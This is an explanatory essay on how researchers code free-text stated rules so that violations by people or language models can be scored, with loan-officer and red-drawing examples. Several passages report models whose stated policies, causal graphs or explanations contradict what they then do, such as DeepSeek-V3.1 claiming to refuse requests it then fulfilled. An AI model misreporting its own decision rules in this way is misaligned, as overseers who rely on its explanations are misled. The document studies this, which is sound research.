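# Coding free-text stated rules so that violations can be scored consistently

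## Stated rules, observed behaviour and the need for coding

Coding, in the behavioural sciences, means sorting free text into categories that a researcher can count and compare. It is useful in experiments where a person or a language model (a program that is trained on large amounts of text and answers in ordinary prose) makes a series of decisions and also states, in its own words, the rule behind them. The researcher wants to know whether the decisions follow the rule. Because the decisions are a list of responses and the rule is a sentence, someone first has to work out which response the rule requires in each case. Two careful readers may work this out differently, and so disagree about whether the same decisions break the rule.

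### The basic experiment

A researcher shows a participant a set of items, which might be drawings, medical records or requests for help, and records a response to each. Before or after this, the researcher asks how the participant decides. The answer is the *stated rule*: what a person or model says, in its own words, about how it decides. A *coder*, who may be a person or a program, then decides what the stated rule predicts, following written instructions known as a *codebook*. The coder's output is the *coded rule*, which gives each item either a predicted response or a mark showing that the rule predicts nothing in particular. A *violation* is a response that differs from the one the coded rule predicts. The *faithfulness rate* is the share of scored items on which the response matches the coded rule, and only items with a prediction are scored:

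faithfulness rate = responses that match the coded rule ÷ items for which the coded rule makes a prediction

Suppose a coded rule makes predictions for eight of ten items, and six of the participant's responses match them. There are two violations, and the faithfulness rate is 6/8, or 75 percent. The participant's behaviour affects only the numerator, while the coder's decisions affect both the numerator and the denominator.

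Psychologists ran versions of this experiment long before language models existed. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984), in *A case of syntactical learning and judgment*, had 50 undergraduates inspect strings generated by an artificial grammar. The students then judged whether further strings were grammatical and reported the basis for their judgements. The reported rules predicted the judgements with no statistically significant remainder.

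In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four language models from 2024 and 2025 to describe their policy on each of 45 categories of potentially harmful request. A separate step turned each policy into predictions, which Mittal compared with how the models responded to actual requests. DeepSeek-V3.1 stated that it refused every request for religious proselytizing, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked and complied with all ten scored requests in that category. Average faithfulness rates ranged from about 0.25 for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to 0.80 for OpenAI's o4-mini.

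Mittal required each model to answer five questions, covering its default response, its exceptions and its sensitivity to phrasing, and ending with a policy sentence that had blanks to fill in. This leaves the coder less to guess, but Mittal acknowledges that the format could push models toward more absolute commitments than they would otherwise make, which would inflate the number of violations. An open question avoids that pressure but leaves the coder more to interpret.

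The order of the steps matters too. A participant who states a rule first may try to follow it, and one who states it last can look back over the responses and find a rule that fits them. With language models, a researcher can prevent both by using separate conversations. Mittal did so, and in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) the models likewise never made choices and reported on them in the same context, so they could not infer their preferences from their earlier choices. Researchers cannot do this with human participants, who may remember the earlier step. They also disagree about when to ask people for a report. Replying to critics, Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1985) argued in *On Consciousness in Syntactic Learning and Judgment* that a report taken at the moment of judgement is more valid than later recall.

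### Why researchers doubt what people and models report

Much of the suspicion of such reports in psychology goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one of its studies, passers-by in a shop looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, said which was the best quality and explained why. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had played a part.

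Nisbett and Wilson concluded from this and many other studies that people often cannot report accurately what influenced a judgement. When asked, people may consult a general theory about what would plausibly cause such a judgement, without examining any memory of how they reached it. They cite a stocking's fabric, and not its position on a table, because quality of fabric is a plausible reason for preferring it.

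Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged limits to this evidence. They granted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that participants in several of their studies may have been right that another influence mattered more. They also said that the studies do not show people could never be accurate.

Later work has found cases where people accurately report how they make choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) gave participants 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine attributes, and then asked how much weight they had put on each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices. For the average participant, reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and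 at 0.57 in a study of films. Morris and colleagues think earlier research on this kind of choice probably misjudged people's awareness because it assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds the results. Only 40 percent of their participants decided that way. Researchers who misdescribe the behaviour or misread the report can therefore mistake their own error for the participant's.

The question has arisen again with language models because people want to supervise them partly by reading their explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations from 18 models help an observer predict what the same model will do on a similar case. Five observers, also language models, predicted the answer once without the explanation and once with it. They made between 11 and 37 percent fewer errors with the explanations, but for the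 models in the paper's detailed breakdown, about 6 to 15 percent of explanations misled all five observers.

One of the misleading explanations came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was given a traffic dilemma in which going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. Hardly any coder would doubt that the stated principle predicts going straight in the second case too.

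Most free text is harder to use. In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026), participants played a card game with a partner and then described their strategy. The researchers classed 13 answers as intuition or no explicit strategy and another 23 as other or uninformative. One player wrote of trying to play cards "when it felt right". It is hard to name a move that would have contradicted this description.

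Free-text answers can be informative even when some are vague. *Determining social mechanisms for sequential decision-making in a virtual pedestrian route choice* (2025) sorted participants' accounts of how they picked a route into ten categories, one of them "unclear". Of the 149 participants who reported following the majority, 116 (78 percent) chose the majority's route, compared with 115 (49 percent) of the 233 who reported some other strategy. What people said was therefore related to what they did, at least for a strategy as easy to check as following the majority.

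### Faithfulness, correctness and cause

A participant can follow a stated rule perfectly even when the rule is wrong. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) used a task in which participants have to discover the meaning of an invented word, such as "wudsy", from examples. The objects vary in size, colour and shape, and a hidden rule determines which are wudsy, for instance the blue ones. Someone who states that *small* objects are wudsy and then picks out exactly the small ones has the wrong rule but a faithfulness rate of 100 percent. Someone else might state the hidden rule correctly and then apply it to only half the objects. Loo and colleagues therefore checked separately whether the rule stated by OpenAI's GPT-4 was correct and whether its classifications followed that rule. Similarly, the students tested by Dulany and colleagues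 had personal rules that were limited in scope, and many were only partly valid as descriptions of the grammar, yet those rules predicted the students' judgements. Many tasks have no correct answer, so a researcher can measure faithfulness but not correctness.

A faithfulness rate cannot show whether the rule *caused* the behaviour. *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (Quine, 1970) distinguishes rules that *fit* behaviour from rules that *guide* it, using the example of Danish schoolboys learning English. Half learn from an old-fashioned grammar book and half from a modern one. The books give different rules but allow exactly the same sentences, so the boys end up sounding alike. Both sets of rules fit every boy's speech because they describe it truly, but each set guides only the half who learned it and use it. Their speech alone does not show which set a boy is using.

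A faithfulness rate measures fit in Quine's sense. A high rate would be expected if the participant consulted the rule before each response, but also if the participant decided in some other way and afterwards thought of a sentence that happens to describe the responses. Nisbett and Wilson thought that even accurate reports arise in the second way, when a person's general theory about causes is right.

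Some studies test more than whether stated rules fit behaviour. Morris and colleagues showed their original participants' choices to other people, who had to work out the weights from the choices alone. These observers were less accurate than the choosers themselves, which suggests that the choosers drew on something besides inference from their own behaviour. Dulany and colleagues simulated the possibility that the students' rules were merely guessed justifications for judgements under unconscious control. Guessing would produce a match as close as the real one about once in 10 billion attempts. This result rules out guessing, but it seems less decisive against the possibility that a student, asked for a reason, looks at the string again and correctly spots the feature that had tipped the judgement.

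The word "faithfulness" needs care here because language model researchers often use it for the stronger, causal claim. They commonly follow the definition in Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), where a faithful explanation accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Parcalabescu and Frank object that existing tests only compare outputs with other outputs and never examine the model's inner workings. They argue that such tests measure "self-consistency", which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) defends the older usage on the grounds that if changing part of the input changes the answer, the researcher has learned something real about how the model reached it, and can check whether the explanation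 mentions that part.

For scoring stated rules, Parcalabescu and Frank's position is the stronger one. A researcher who compares responses with a coded rule may not have changed any input, and learns only whether the two agree. "Faithfulness" below therefore means faithfulness *to the stated rule*, with no claim about inner workings. Their more modest claim is that a faithful explanation must at least be consistent with behaviour, but when the explanation is a sentence, a mismatch counts against the speaker only if the coder has read the sentence correctly.

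### An invented example

In an invented example, a participant sees thirteen drawings of the same object. Red covers 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 55, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 percent of its area, and the rest is white. (These levels come from *When to Call an Apple Red* by Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), whose human participants gave their rule as a number on a slider, so there was no free text to code.) Asked whether the object in each drawing is red or white, the participant answers "white" for the four drawings from 0 to 20 percent and "red" for the nine from 30 percent upward.

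The researcher then asks when the participant calls something red. Imagine three possible replies:

- "When most of it is red."
- "When a good amount of it is red."
- "When it looks red to me."

A person who had just given these thirteen answers might naturally offer any of the three replies. The faithfulness rate will differ between them even though the behaviour is the same. "Most" has a fairly firm ordinary meaning, so a coder can hold the participant to it. "A good amount" has no agreed boundary. "Looks red to me" places the boundary in the participant's own perception, which the coder can check only against the answers themselves. If three participants behaved identically and each gave a different one of these replies, their scores would appear to show that some people follow their own rules better than others, when only the wording varied.

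Before using any of the three replies to score answers, the coder has to decide whether to follow the speaker's words or what the speaker probably meant, and where a word like "most" starts to apply. The rule may not cover some drawings, and the coder needs a separate way to handle a rule that no answer could break. The coder must also decide whether to look at the thirteen answers before reading the rule, and whether to count an answer that does not match the rule as a violation or as a misjudgement of the drawing.

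## Turning a stated rule into predictions

A coder can work out what a stated rule predicts by analysing the text, by giving the rule to someone else to follow, or by translating it into a program. The researcher can also ask the speaker to state the rule in a form that needs little interpretation. Each method fills gaps in the rule differently, so the same rule can yield different predictions.

### The coded rule as a function

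In mathematical terms, the coder's output is a function. Let *X* be the set of items and *R* the set of possible responses. The coded rule *c* assigns to each item either one response or, where the rule predicts nothing in particular, the mark "undetermined":

c: X → R ∪ {undetermined}

The participant's actual response to item *x* is *b(x)*. A violation occurs when *c(x)* is a response that differs from *b(x)*. *Coverage* is the share of items for which *c(x)* is a response.

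The function takes only the item as input, not the participant's response to it. If the coder lets the response influence the prediction, some predictions will match the response only because of that influence. The function also gives a prediction for every item, including those the speaker never had in mind when stating the rule, and most of the coder's work is deciding what the rule predicts for those items.

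### A worked example

A loan officer who can approve or decline each application might give this rule: "I approve people with a stable job unless they have too much debt."

The coder first settles the scope. The officer spoke of "people", so the rule doesn't cover companies that apply for loans. The condition is having a stable job, and the response is approval. "Unless" introduces an exception that takes precedence over the condition. Since the only two responses are approving and declining, the officer should decline someone who has both a stable job and too much debt. If the officer had said "I approve people with a stable job and turn down people with too much debt", the same applicant would fall under two clauses that require opposite responses, and the coder would have to choose between them.

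The sentence covers people with stable jobs but gives no default for everyone else. The coder in this example assumes, as most listeners would, that the officer declines everyone else, but the officer never said so. The vague words also need cut-offs, so the coder decides that a job is stable after one year, that self-employment counts as a job, and that debt is "too much" when repayments take more than 40 percent of income.

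The result is a short list. The coder reads it from the top for each applicant and stops at the first line that applies:

1. If the applicant is not a person, the item is undetermined.
2. If repayments take more than 40 percent of income, decline.
3. If the applicant has had the same job or trade for at least a year, approve.
4. Otherwise, decline.

The table applies the list to eight applicants and shows which predictions follow from the officer's words and which depend on something the coder added.

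| Applicant | Time in job | Repayments as share of income | Words alone | Coded rule | Supplied by the coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 12 years | 0% | Approve | Approve | Nothing |
| Nurse | 8 years | 110% | Decline | Decline | Nothing |
| Electrician | 6 years | 38% | Undetermined | Approve | Cut-off for debt |
| Driver | 5 years | 45% | Undetermined | Decline | Cut-off for debt |
| Shop assistant | 4 months, permanent contract | 5% | Undetermined | Decline | Cut-off for "stable"; default |
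| Freelance designer | 9 years | 10% | Undetermined | Approve | Self-employment counts as a job |
| Unemployed cook | None | 0% | Undetermined | Decline | Default |
| Bakery (a company) | Not applicable | 20% | Undetermined | Undetermined | Nothing |

The rule's wording alone gives a prediction for two of the eight cases, a coverage of 25 percent. The coder's additions raise the number to seven, so five of the seven predictions depend partly on the coder's judgement.

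Suppose the officer declined the nurse and the cook and approved everyone else. Five of the seven predictions match, so the faithfulness rate is 71 percent, and the two violations are the driver and the shop assistant. A second coder might put the debt limit at 50 percent, count any permanent contract as a stable job, and find no violations. Both readings are consistent with the officer's sentence. A record like the last column at least lets other people see which violations depend on a cut-off that the officer never stated.

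### When many responses would satisfy the rule

A loan officer has two possible responses, but someone summarising a news article has an enormous number, so no rule about summarising would let a coder predict the exact wording. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the prediction as a set of acceptable outputs. In the paper's example, a model explains that a summary should include the key event. Given an article about the opening ceremony of the 2024 Paris Olympics, an observer can expect a summary that mentions the ceremony, whatever its wording.

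The definition of a coded rule can be extended so that *c(x)* is a subset of *R*, the set of possible responses, and any response outside that subset is a violation. If the rule predicts one particular response, *c(x)* has a single member. If the item is undetermined, *c(x)* is the whole of *R*, because every response is acceptable. *c(x)* can also be empty, when two clauses of a rule require incompatible responses and nothing in the text ranks the clauses. Every response would then count as a violation, so it seems fairer to mark the item as undetermined and record the conflict.

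Nobody can list all the acceptable summaries of an article. Limpijankit and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo split each explanation into small pieces of information, such as "key event" or "quotations". If *A* is the set of these elements, the acceptable outputs for an item are:

c(x) = {r in R : r contains every element of A that occurs in x}

Human annotators then checked which elements appeared in the model's output for a new article. The researchers gave partial credit, so a summary with two of three required elements earned two thirds of a point, although it would be a violation under the strict definition. On this measure, which they call precision, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.81 when it explained before answering and 0.89 when it explained afterwards. On a medical advice task, the scores were 0.51 and 0.59.

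Medical explanations were also harder to code. "Persistent nasal discharge" is part of a condition and has no obvious counterpart in the advice, so the researchers had to separate details about the patient from recommended actions. Annotators judged that GPT-4 Turbo had split 96 percent of the news explanations correctly but only 57 percent of the medical ones. As a check, the researchers gave the model its original explanation while it wrote the new output, and it scored 1.00. Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that the low medical scores come from the model's behaviour rather than their method. The check shows that a model can get a perfect score by following its explanation, but it gives less assurance about the coding, because a list that omits or misclassifies an element no longer represents what the model stated.

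### Small rules for an artificial grammar

In their 1984 artificial-grammar experiment, Dulany and colleagues avoided much of this interpretation by collecting the rules in small pieces. Students judged whether each test string, a meaningless sequence of letters, was grammatical. They then marked the letters that made it seem grammatical or seemed to break the grammar. The researchers treated each mark as a rule about a single feature.

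They then scored the *validity* of each rule, meaning how often it would give the right answer on test strings that had the feature. Suppose a student underlined "TX" at the beginning of a string. If ten test strings began with TX and eight were grammatical, the rule "strings that begin with TX are grammatical" would have a validity of 0.8. If students relied on such rules, the average validity of a student's rules should be close to the share of strings that the student judged correctly. It was, and in this sense the reported rules predicted the judgements.

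Validity compares a rule with the grammar. A faithfulness rate would instead compare the rule with the student's other judgements, by checking whether the student also accepted the *other* strings that began with TX. The mark and the judgement on the same string agree almost automatically, because a student who accepts a string underlines something in it.

That comparison would also need an order of precedence. *A critical reappraisal of the evidence for unconscious abstraction of deterministic rules* describes Dulany and colleagues' view that people who study such strings learn many simple rules rather than a single integrated grammar. One string can easily contain both a feature that a student has treated as a good sign and one that the same student has treated as a bad sign, and the marks do not show which should take precedence.

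Reber, Allen and Regan replied in 1985, defending the view that the students' knowledge was unconscious and abstract and objecting to how Dulany and colleagues had collected the reports. Dulany and colleagues answered with simulations that make it very unlikely that the marks were guessed justifications, but the format of the reports remains a problem. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry point out that people can decline to answer when they report freely, but not when they are given a forced-choice question. They add that this makes it unclear whether a forced-choice test measures explicit or implicit knowledge, and they cite both sides of this exchange as an example. A student who has to mark every string cannot leave any of them undetermined for the coder, even when no rule came to mind.

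According to *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge*, researchers such as Reber, who hold that some knowledge cannot be consciously accessed, typically rely on verbal reports that resemble recall, while their critics use tests that resemble recognition. People can usually recognise more than they can recall, so the disagreement over whether people can state their rules may arise partly because researchers elicited the rules in different ways.

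### Giving the rule to someone else

A researcher can also give the text to another person and see what that person does with it. Psychologists call such people *yoked* participants, because each works from one speaker's instructions. In *Role of Implicit and Explicit Processes in Learning from Examples* (Mathews, Buss and colleagues, 1989), participants learned to pick out strings that fitted an artificial grammar, and stopped at intervals to give instructions for an unseen partner. The partners did better than chance, but not as well as their instructors. In *Insight without Awareness* (Stanley, Mathews and colleagues, 1989), participants learned to control a simulated system such as a sugar factory, and tended to improve at the task before they could give instructions that helped anyone else.

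The speakers may have known more than they could put into words, or their partners may have misunderstood good instructions or applied them carelessly. A much larger study, *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues, 2021), gives some idea of how often people fail to follow written procedures. It used 400 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. "Describers" saw the examples and wrote instructions for "builders", who saw only those instructions and the new grid.

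For 354 of the puzzles (88 percent), at least one builder produced the correct grid from a description, but on average builders succeeded only about half the time. Describers also had to construct the correct grid for the puzzle they had just described. They succeeded about 75 percent of the time, and the researchers discarded the descriptions of those who failed. Since even people who had seen the examples and written the instructions often failed, a single failure by a builder is weak evidence that a description was unclear. A success is better evidence that it was clear, because a builder is unlikely to draw a whole grid correctly by luck.

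In a task with only two responses, luck matters much more, and the follower may also already know something about the task. Comparing followers with a control group that does the same task without instructions shows how much of the followers' success comes from the rule.

All three studies compared followers' responses with the correct answers. To measure faithfulness, a researcher has to compare each follower's response with the *speaker's* response to the same item, because a speaker and a follower could each get 70 percent of the strings right and still disagree about many of them.

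Followers also fill gaps in a rule without anyone noticing. Someone who applies the loan officer's rule to the shop assistant will approve or decline, and the response sheet will not show that the rule left the case open. Researchers can allow "the rule doesn't tell me" as an answer, or give the same rule to several followers and treat items they disagree on as undetermined. The same precautions make sense when the follower is a language model, as the observers were in the study by Mayne and colleagues.

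### Translating the rule into a program

A program gives the same prediction every time, and writing one exposes at least some of the gaps in the rule, because a line of code that tests for "too much debt" will not run until someone has defined the phrase. The four-line list for the loan officer is already close to a program.

Acquaviva and colleagues tried to automate this translation for their puzzles. They built a small programming language with 103 basic operations and trained a system to propose programs in it. They counted a puzzle as solved if any of the system's three most likely programs produced the correct grid. The system solved 1 of 183 test puzzles from the written descriptions alone and 18 from the original example grids alone. The best version used both and solved 22.

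Language models have since become far better at turning descriptions into code, so these counts are a poor guide to what a researcher could do now, but the reasons for the failures are still instructive. A describer could write that one shape should "bump into" another and trust the builder to understand, while a programmer has to choose an exact operation. Much of the text also wasn't commands. The researchers labelled 532 phrases from successful descriptions and found that steps to carry out, phrases that told the builder what sort of thing to look for, and phrases that let the builder check the result were about equally common.

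Stated rules can include examples as well as commands. Suppose a loan officer states a rule about applicants with "too much debt" and adds, "so a nurse with a small car loan would be fine". A translator that handles only commands may discard the example or turn it into a special clause about nurses. A careful coder would use it to narrow down what "too much debt" means.

The example grids helped the software because it could discard any program that failed to reproduce them. If someone coding a stated rule used the participant's responses in the same way, keeping the program that reproduced most of them, the program would fit the behaviour partly because the coder had chosen it to do so. The coder can legitimately check a program against cases that the speaker mentions while stating the rule, like the nurse with the car loan, because those cases are part of the rule.

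### Asking for a rule in checkable form

A researcher can reduce the need for interpretation by controlling the form of the speaker's answer. *Do LLMs Follow Their Self-Reported Causal Graphs?* (2026) describes an audit in which each language model had to state its rule for a task, either university admissions or loan defaults, as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. A graph for loan defaults might have an arrow from income to default and none from the applicant's first name. Each model then made predictions in fresh conversations in which it could not see its graph.

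The audit treats a model's graph as a set of commitments that its predictions can violate. If the graph gives a variable no influence on the outcome, changing that variable should not change the prediction. A model should also ignore information that only becomes available after the outcome. For instance, a record of calls from a debt collector might reveal that a borrower had defaulted, but no lender could have seen it when deciding on the loan. The models' graphs often contained clear commitments of this sort, and their predictions frequently violated them. Reminding the models of the graph did not eliminate the violations, and random variation in their answers did not fully explain them. A companion paper, *Before Normative and Moral Alignment*, stresses that the audit does not test whether the graph is true or fair.

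A rule stating that a factor is ignored often predicts no particular response to a single item. A loan officer's statement "I pay no attention to age" doesn't predict whether a given applicant will get a loan, but it does predict that two applicants who differ only in age will get the same answer. A coder can write this as a function that takes a pair of items and predicts "same response." Coding each applicant separately would yield no predictions and miss a claim that is easy to test.

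Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Behave as Claimed?*, limited the model's report to "yes" or "no". They gave a model five worked examples and a further mathematics or trivia question, and asked whether it could answer that question correctly if they removed, say, the last example. They then removed the example, asked the question and marked the answer. The report counted as a match if the model said "yes" and answered correctly, or said "no" and answered wrongly.

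On average across the models, only 52 percent of the claims matched. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the strongest models in the study, reached between 77 and 84 percent.

The match rates need interpretation even though no coder had to interpret the claims. On the mathematics problems with the last example removed, Meta's Llama3-8B had a match rate of 54 percent, and every match was a "no" followed by a wrong answer. This is the pattern one would expect from a model that says "no" to everything, whose match rate would equal its error rate. GPT-4o reached 77 percent on the same problems: in 52 percent of all cases it said "yes" and was right, and in 25 percent it said "no" and was wrong. That is better evidence that its claims tracked its behaviour. The claims also differ from a stated rule because they forecast success on one question and do not describe how the model decides.

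### What a structured question can add to a rule

There is a strong case for structured questions when a researcher wants to compare many speakers. If everyone gives a debt limit as a number, coders cannot disagree about what "too much" means, and no speaker benefits from being vague. Mittal's template for safety policies is appealing for the same reasons.

The drawback is that a question can create the rule it was meant to record. If asked for the highest acceptable level of debt, the loan officer will probably name one, perhaps 40 percent, even if the officer had previously weighed debt against savings and length of employment and had never used a fixed limit. When the officer later approves the driver at 45 percent, the coder records a violation. Yet the approval may be entirely consistent with how the officer has always worked, and contradict only a number the officer came up with to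 complete the form. The same may be true of a model that fills in a template or draws a graph on request. The causal-graph audit does not show whether its frequent violations occurred because models disregarded rules they already had or because they had no such rules before someone asked for a graph.

A sensible compromise is to ask the open question first, then the structured one, and to code the answers as two stated rules. The structured question should include an option such as "I have no fixed limit". If an officer chooses it, the electrician and driver cases remain undetermined, which lowers coverage. If the officer names a limit, the coder can use it in the second rule but should not add it to the first, because the officer did not volunteer it.

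## Literal and charitable readings of a rule

A coder reads the rule literally by adding nothing to the loan officer's words, and charitably by adding what most listeners would assume. With the coder's additions, the officer's faithfulness rate was 71 percent. Under the literal reading it is 100 percent, because the words predict a response only for the teacher and the nurse, and the officer acted as predicted with both.

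### The case for each reading

In a *literal reading*, the coder uses only the ordinary meaning of the rule's words. If the words do not require a particular response to an item, the coder marks the item as undetermined. In a *charitable reading*, the coder uses what the speaker most plausibly meant. To judge this more precisely, the coder can ask what a sensible listener who knew the question and the setting, but not the responses, would take the speaker to be committed to.

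A charitable reading can be stricter than a literal one. The loan officer scores worse on the charitable reading because listeners infer commitments that the officer never stated. The literal reading is harsher on people who overstate their rules. For example, an officer who says "I always approve teachers" and then turns down a teacher with forged payslips has literally broken the rule, but no sensible listener would have expected the officer to approve a forger.

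The argument for literal coding goes like this:

1. Different coders should get the same predictions from the same rule, or the score will depend on who did the coding.
2. People who share a language largely agree on what its words mean, but they have to guess what a speaker had in mind.
3. A coder who is free to guess can nearly always find an intention that fits the responses, and so can save any speaker from a violation.
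4. Coders should therefore keep to the words and leave everything else undetermined.

The argument for charitable coding starts from how people talk:

1. A stated rule answers a question, and people who answer questions leave out what they expect the listener to fill in.
2. Listeners generally do fill it in, and speakers rely on this.
3. The speaker's rule therefore includes what the speaker left for the listener to fill in.
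4. A coder who stops at the words is testing the speaker against a rule that the speaker doesn't hold.

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives the standard account of how listeners infer what speakers leave unsaid. It distinguishes what a speaker says from what the speaker *implicates*, or conveys without saying. In one example, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The passer-by has not said that the garage is open, but the remark would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought it was closed. Listeners can draw such conclusions because they assume that speakers are cooperating, which includes giving enough information, having evidence for it, keeping to the point and being clear.

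Grice's account of conversational implicature partly answers the worry that a charitable reading can excuse anyone. For Grice, a listener must be able to work out an implicature by argument, using the words, the context, shared background knowledge and the assumption of cooperation. A coder who reads something unstated into a rule can write that argument down for others to check. If no such argument is available, the coder has no grounds for the addition. Grice also accepted that a remark may have several possible explanations, which leaves its implicature indeterminate. In that case, the coder should mark the item as undetermined.

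Philosophers also use "charity" for a more demanding principle, associated with Quine and Donald Davidson. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language by watching what its speakers say and do. Davidson asked how anyone could work out a speaker's meanings and beliefs together, knowing neither in advance. The interpreter has to assume that speakers are mostly right about their surroundings, because otherwise their behaviour would give no clue to what their words mean. On this view, if someone says "most of it is red" to explain why they called a drawing red, but only 30 percent of it is, the interpreter has some evidence that this person uses "most" in an unusual way.

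That may be sensible for a translator, but it defeats the purpose of scoring. If the responses determine what the rule means, they can hardly violate it, and the same problem arises whenever a coder picks a reading after seeing the responses. Richard Grandy's 1973 principle of humanity suits coding better. Under it, interpreters attribute to a speaker the beliefs and desires they would have had themselves in the speaker's circumstances, which leaves room for understandable mistakes.

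### "When" and "only when"

Taken literally, "I call it red when most of it is red" covers only the drawings that are mostly red. Many listeners would also conclude that the speaker calls the other drawings white. Linguists call this step from "if" to "if and only if" *conditional perfection*. Geis and Zwicky named it in 1971 and illustrated it with the sentence "If you mow the lawn, I will give you five dollars." A child would probably conclude that not mowing means no five dollars, although the sentence doesn't cover that case. The conclusion no longer follows if the parent has just offered another way to earn five dollars, such as tidying a bedroom.

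A literal reading of "if" differs from the "if" of textbook logic, where "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false. According to *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), philosophers, linguists and logicians almost universally consider this a very poor approximation to the ordinary word. Suppose the loan officer says, "I approve no one if they have too much debt." This denies that "if they have too much debt, I approve them" is true of any applicant. In textbook logic, that conditional is automatically true of anyone without too much debt, so the officer's sentence would imply that every applicant has too much debt and that the officer declines them all.

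Experiments on how often people hear "if" as "if and only if", a reading called conditional perfection, have given mixed results. Cariani and Rips, in *Experimenting with (Conditional) Perfection*, ran seven experiments with about 32 students in each. In a typical item, Mary says, "If John understood Chapter 5, then John did well on the test," and students judge whether various conclusions follow. The step from "John understood Chapter 5" to "John did well" is valid on either reading of "if". Conditional perfection also allows the step from "John did not understand Chapter 5" to "John did not do well", which does not follow from Mary's words alone.

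A coder who goes from "less than half of it is red" to "white" is taking the reverse step. Students accepted this step on about half of the trials in which Mary was answering the question "Did John do well on the test?" Removing the question made no reliable difference, and neither did asking Mary for "all the ways" John could have done well. Acceptance clearly rose only when Mary added that this was the *only* way, or that she was listing *all* of them. These results are evidence that listeners don't always fill in what a speaker leaves out.

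John could have done well for many reasons, including luck, so listeners had little cause to think that Mary's answer was complete. In *Conditional inference and access to alternatives*, Evcen, Bale and Barner used a situation with fewer possibilities. Participants watched videos in which Mary, wearing headphones, tried three coloured buttons that played animal sounds. She then said, "If you press the blue button, it will play a dog barking." Participants were more likely to conclude that only the blue button played a dog barking if someone had asked her which button played a dog sound than if someone had asked what the blue button did. In another experiment, participants were more likely to conclude this when the speaker knew about all the alternatives than when she knew about only some.

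Farr found that people read "if" as "if and only if" significantly more often when the condition is the focus of the sentence, and seldom do so otherwise. *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) reproduces the "if and only if" reading in a formal model of a listener who reasons about why a speaker chose those words.

The participant with the thirteen drawings is more like Mary with the buttons than Mary with the test. The researcher asked when the participant calls something red, which is a question about the condition, and the only other answer was "white". If the participant also called less red drawings red, mentioning only the mostly red ones would have been an incomplete answer. This argument, which is of the kind Grice required, supports reading "when" as "only when". But it depends on speakers knowing all the conditions under which they respond in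 a certain way, which Nisbett and Wilson doubted. A coder who reads the rule this way may therefore be assuming that the speaker's account is complete, which the experiment is meant to test.

### Quantities, scope and relative adjectives

"Some" is literally compatible with "all", but listeners often take it to mean "some but not all". Evcen and colleagues describe an experiment by Bergen and Grodner in which people read that some investments had lost money, followed by a sentence about "the rest". They read "the rest" faster if the speaker had compiled the report meticulously than if the speaker had only skimmed it. Apparently, when a well-informed speaker said "some", they had already inferred that other investments had not lost money.

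"Most" can suggest "not all" in the same way. But someone who calls a drawing red when most of it is red would surely also call it red when all of it is. A coder who automatically added "but not all" would predict "white" for the completely red drawing. A charitable coder starts with a word's usual implications but drops them when the context makes them absurd.

Speakers also leave limits on their rules unstated. A loan officer who says "I approve everyone with a stable job" means everyone who applies, and probably only those who ask for an ordinary sum. Taken literally, the rule would also require approving a teacher who asked for ten million pounds. A charitable coder can exclude that case but needs to record the exclusion, because it is easy to explain away an inconvenient response by appealing to an unstated limit.

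Relative adjectives such as "large" and "tall" need a standard of comparison. A loan of £20,000 may be large for a car and small for a house, and the officer's rule "I turn down large loans" doesn't specify which comparison applies. Read literally, the rule therefore gives no prediction for many loans. A charitable coder might compare each loan with others for the same purpose if the officer's reply or the setting suggests it. Sometimes neither does, and the coder then has no basis for choosing a comparison.

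### Scoring "when most of it is red"

The participant used "white" for the four drawings that were 0 to 20 percent red and "red" for the nine that were 30 percent or more red. The table shows how the reply "When most of it is red" scores under several readings.

| "When" | "Most" | Items with a prediction | Violations | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One way only | More than half | 6 of 13 | 0 | 100% |
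| Only when | More than half | 13 of 13 | 3 | 77% |
| Only when | More than half, but not all | 13 of 13 | 4 | 69% |
| Only when | About 30 percent or more | 13 of 13 | 0 | 100% |

The top row shows the literal reading. Six drawings are more than half red, and the participant called all six "red". The rule makes no prediction for the other seven, so coverage is only 46 percent despite the perfect score.

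The second row is the most plausible charitable reading. Under this reading, the rule predicts "white" for the seven drawings that are half red or less, but the participant called three of these "red", at 30, 40 and 50 percent. The third row adds the absurd condition "not all", which produces a fourth violation, at 100 percent.

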